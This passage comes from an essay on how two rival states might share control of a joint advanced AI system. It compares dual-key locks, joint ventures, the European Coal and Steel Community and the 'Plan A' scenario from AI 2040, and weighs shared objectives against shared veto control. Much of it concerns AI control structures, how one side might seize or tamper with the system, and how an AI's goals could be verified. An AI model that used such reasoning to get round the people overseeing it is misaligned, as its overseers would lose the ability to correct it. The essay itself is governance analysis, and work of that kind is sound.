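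The dual-key missile example is encouraging evidence that shared locks can work, but it provides little evidence about deadlock, because the two governments were close allies and never disagreed over an actual launch. Most importantly, a missile can deter attack without being launched, so nothing is lost when one officer refuses to turn a key. If a deadlock stopped a joint AI system that ran power grids and hospitals, the stoppage itself would do damage.

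A company with two equal owners is a better test because it has to act every day. In 2003, BP and a group of Russian billionaires formed the oil company TNK-BP, with each side owning half. By 2008 they were fighting over its strategy and management, and its chief executive, Robert Dudley, left Russia and tried to run it from abroad. In 2011 the Russian partners went to court and blocked a separate Arctic deal between BP and the state oil company Rosneft, and the deal collapsed. Rosneft bought out both owners in 2013 for about $55 billion.

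Even so, the venture was very profitable, and BP received more than twice its original investment in dividends despite the repeated crises that equal control produced. But the partners could go to court and had a buyer to end the dispute. Many equally owned companies also have a clause that lets one partner name a price at which the other must either buy or sell. A partner that sells its half can invest the money elsewhere, but a state that gave up its half of a decisive AI system might not be able to buy security with the proceeds.

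### A mandate for former enemies

The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries founded by treaty in 1951, is a useful precedent for a compromise objective. France wanted secure access to German coal, and West Germany wanted to end Allied controls on its industry. The treaty created a High Authority whose members promised to take no instructions from any government. The Authority had to pursue several goals at once, including steady supplies, low prices, equal access for buyers and better conditions for workers.

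The treaty set no weights for its goals. In 1958 the Community's court ruled that the High Authority had to keep reconciling the goals, and could give one of them priority when it couldn't satisfy them all. This left much of the bargain to the judgment of nine officials, and the member states accepted it. The treaty expired in 2002, after its full fifty-year term.

The High Authority needed the governments' joint consent for drastic measures, though, so the Community combined a shared mandate with some shared control. When unsold coal piled up in 1958 and 1959, the High Authority asked the governments to let it limit production, and they refused. In 1980 they allowed limits on steel production.

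The European Coal and Steel Community's members also had advantages that A and B lack. West Germany and France both relied on American protection and weren't racing each other to build a decisive weapon. Companies and governments could challenge the High Authority in court. Its officials explained their decisions in public, and no government could quickly and secretly retrain them.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends spreading AI power among many separate systems. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down. They make AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040.

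The plan also tries to make progress reversible through "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since the deal began. Each side might hold a kill switch for its rival's chips, or the new data centres might be built in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war. This would be extremely valuable to B because a renewed race would start closer to the original terms, keeping B's fallback near 0.32 instead of letting it drop as A grew.

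In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the states could check each other by tracking new chips, finding existing ones and moving them into data centres that both sides can inspect. The plan assumes that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive lead. Alexander also warns that arms control deals don't last forever. The START and New START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026.

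Plan A sets common limits on the AI systems' abilities and leaves time to debate their values, rather than giving them a compromise objective. Alexander, speaking only for himself, expects that each country would probably give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose, and that the AIs would then bargain over any conflicts. This postpones the question of how much weight each side's values should get until AI systems can negotiate reliably. By then, one side may be much stronger than the other.

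The systems would share a few rules, such as the bans on slavery and torture in the scenario's plans for space. Around 2040, once everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned, the governments would also give them control of matters such as nuclear weapons, while people kept control of ordinary policy. An AI could then refuse to launch missiles if a leader ordered it for no reason. When a reader of *AI 2040* pointed out that even torture is hard to define, a co-author of the plan replied that by then people should mostly leave such questions to the AIs, but agreed that making AIs wise enough for this could be very difficult.

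Another reader objected that total research transparency is irreversible, since nobody can make a published method secret again. For instance, someone could use new techniques to improve models that are already public. The plan would therefore allow growth in computing power to be reversed, but not the spread of knowledge.

### Those outside the bargain

A policy can be Pareto-optimal for A and B and terrible for everyone else. Suppose the joint system can dump toxic waste in a third state, C, which would benefit A and B by 0.01 each and harm C by 0.30. If neither A nor B cares about C, every Pareto-optimal policy includes the dumping, because leaving it out would make both of them worse off. If only A cares about C, an equal-weight objective rules out the dumping only when A values C's losses at more than a fifteenth of its own.

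C's interests are a moral reason to include it, and A and B also have selfish reasons. If an excluded C had a 10% chance of wrecking the joint system, for example by sabotage or by starting its own race, A and B would lose 0.10 on average. They would do better to give C any share smaller than 0.10 in return for its cooperation. *How to make the future better* recommends assuring other countries that they will keep their sovereignty after artificial general intelligence arrives, so that they feel less need to race. It also suggests developing the technology through a multilateral project, partly to stop any single country from dominating the rest.

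Adding members makes a deal harder to reach and the system harder to correct. Suppose every state can veto a correction, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so. A correction would pass about 90% of the time with two states, 60% with ten, and 8% with fifty. Each new member also brings more secrets to protect and more claims to verify. Including many states could delay a deal until the race is over.

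A and B could avoid this by giving outsiders benefits without vetoes. Similarly, in Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, other countries follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but have very little say. Under such an arrangement, C would depend on the goodwill of A and B, which might fade once they no longer needed its chips or its silence. The system's objective could protect C more firmly by including a rule against leaving any outsider worse off than it would have been without the system. But the builders would have to estimate how C would have fared without the system, and C would have a reason to dispute their estimate.

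Dividing resources can lock in unfairness at least as firmly as a badly weighted objective. Many of the people a deal affects don't have a state to speak for them. If A's government can do as it likes with its share, a ruler could use it to oppress A's citizens, perhaps permanently. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* similarly objects that, in Plan A's long-term vision, today's distribution of wealth would shape permanent property rights in space, so some people would always own far more of it than others.

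### Could the objective do the work alone?

A powerful joint system might make millions of decisions a day, and two officers could understand only a handful of them. They would have to rely on the system's explanations, so their keys would give them much less control than they seemed to. The system's objective would decide almost everything. On this view, the states should put their effort into the objective instead of arguing over keys.

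Another advantage of a shared objective is that it applies the original terms to new questions, whereas with shared keys the states would have to bargain over each one from whatever positions they then held. The system can also give up one state's minor concerns to serve the other's major ones, thousands of times a day, without a negotiation each time. B would gain little from a key once builders can give a system an agreed goal and prove that it has that goal, and an enforcer can protect the system from tampering.

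The argument against a shared objective is that nobody can do these things yet, and that protecting the objective also depends on who controls it. Unless the states make the objective permanent, including any mistakes in it, someone must be able to change it. If A can change it alone, B has only A's promise not to, and if both must approve changes, the states share control after all. Keys and chips also have a great practical advantage because B's inspectors can see them.

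This second argument is stronger for now because it assumes only ordinary distrust, while the first depends on a solution to alignment. But the second argument shows only that the states must divide control over changes to the system. They needn't approve everything the system does.

### Mixed designs

The mixture that loses the least value uses a compromise objective for ordinary work and requires both states' consent for changing the system and for a few irreversible actions, such as using military force. If these cases account for a tenth of the system's value and, as in the first table, waiting for consent wastes a tenth of whatever it covers, the total value falls only from 1 to 0.99. The Coal and Steel Community worked roughly this way, though its experience suggests that the states should agree in advance on what counts as an emergency.

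A and B could also pool only part of their capacity. Suppose they put 40% into a joint system and run the other 60% separately, still losing a tenth of the separate part. The total is 0.94, and the Nash split gives A 0.55 and B 0.39. If B owns 42% of the separate part, it would keep about 0.23 even if A seized the joint system. B could therefore accept a 43% chance of seizure instead of 24%. This assumes that A couldn't use the captured system to take B's separate one, so B would need enough separate capacity to defend it.

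A and B could also keep separate systems under one enforcer with a narrow job. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses an idea from Plan A's supplement on space, in which every probe sent to settle space would have to help enforce property rights. Owners could pursue their own goals within their shares but could not seize anyone else's. Reputation works too slowly to enforce these rights in space, since news of cheating could take millions of years to reach possible trading partners. On Earth, A and B could use a joint system just to watch for hidden data centres and attacks. They would only have to agree on a few prohibitions, which are easier to write and test than a full compromise between their values.

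The states could also change the mix over time. They might begin with separate systems and a small joint monitor, then give the joint system more work as inspectors get better at confirming its goal. At each stage, B should keep enough of its own programme to be able to leave the joint system. It should close that programme only when the remaining chance of cheating is low enough to accept without a fallback.
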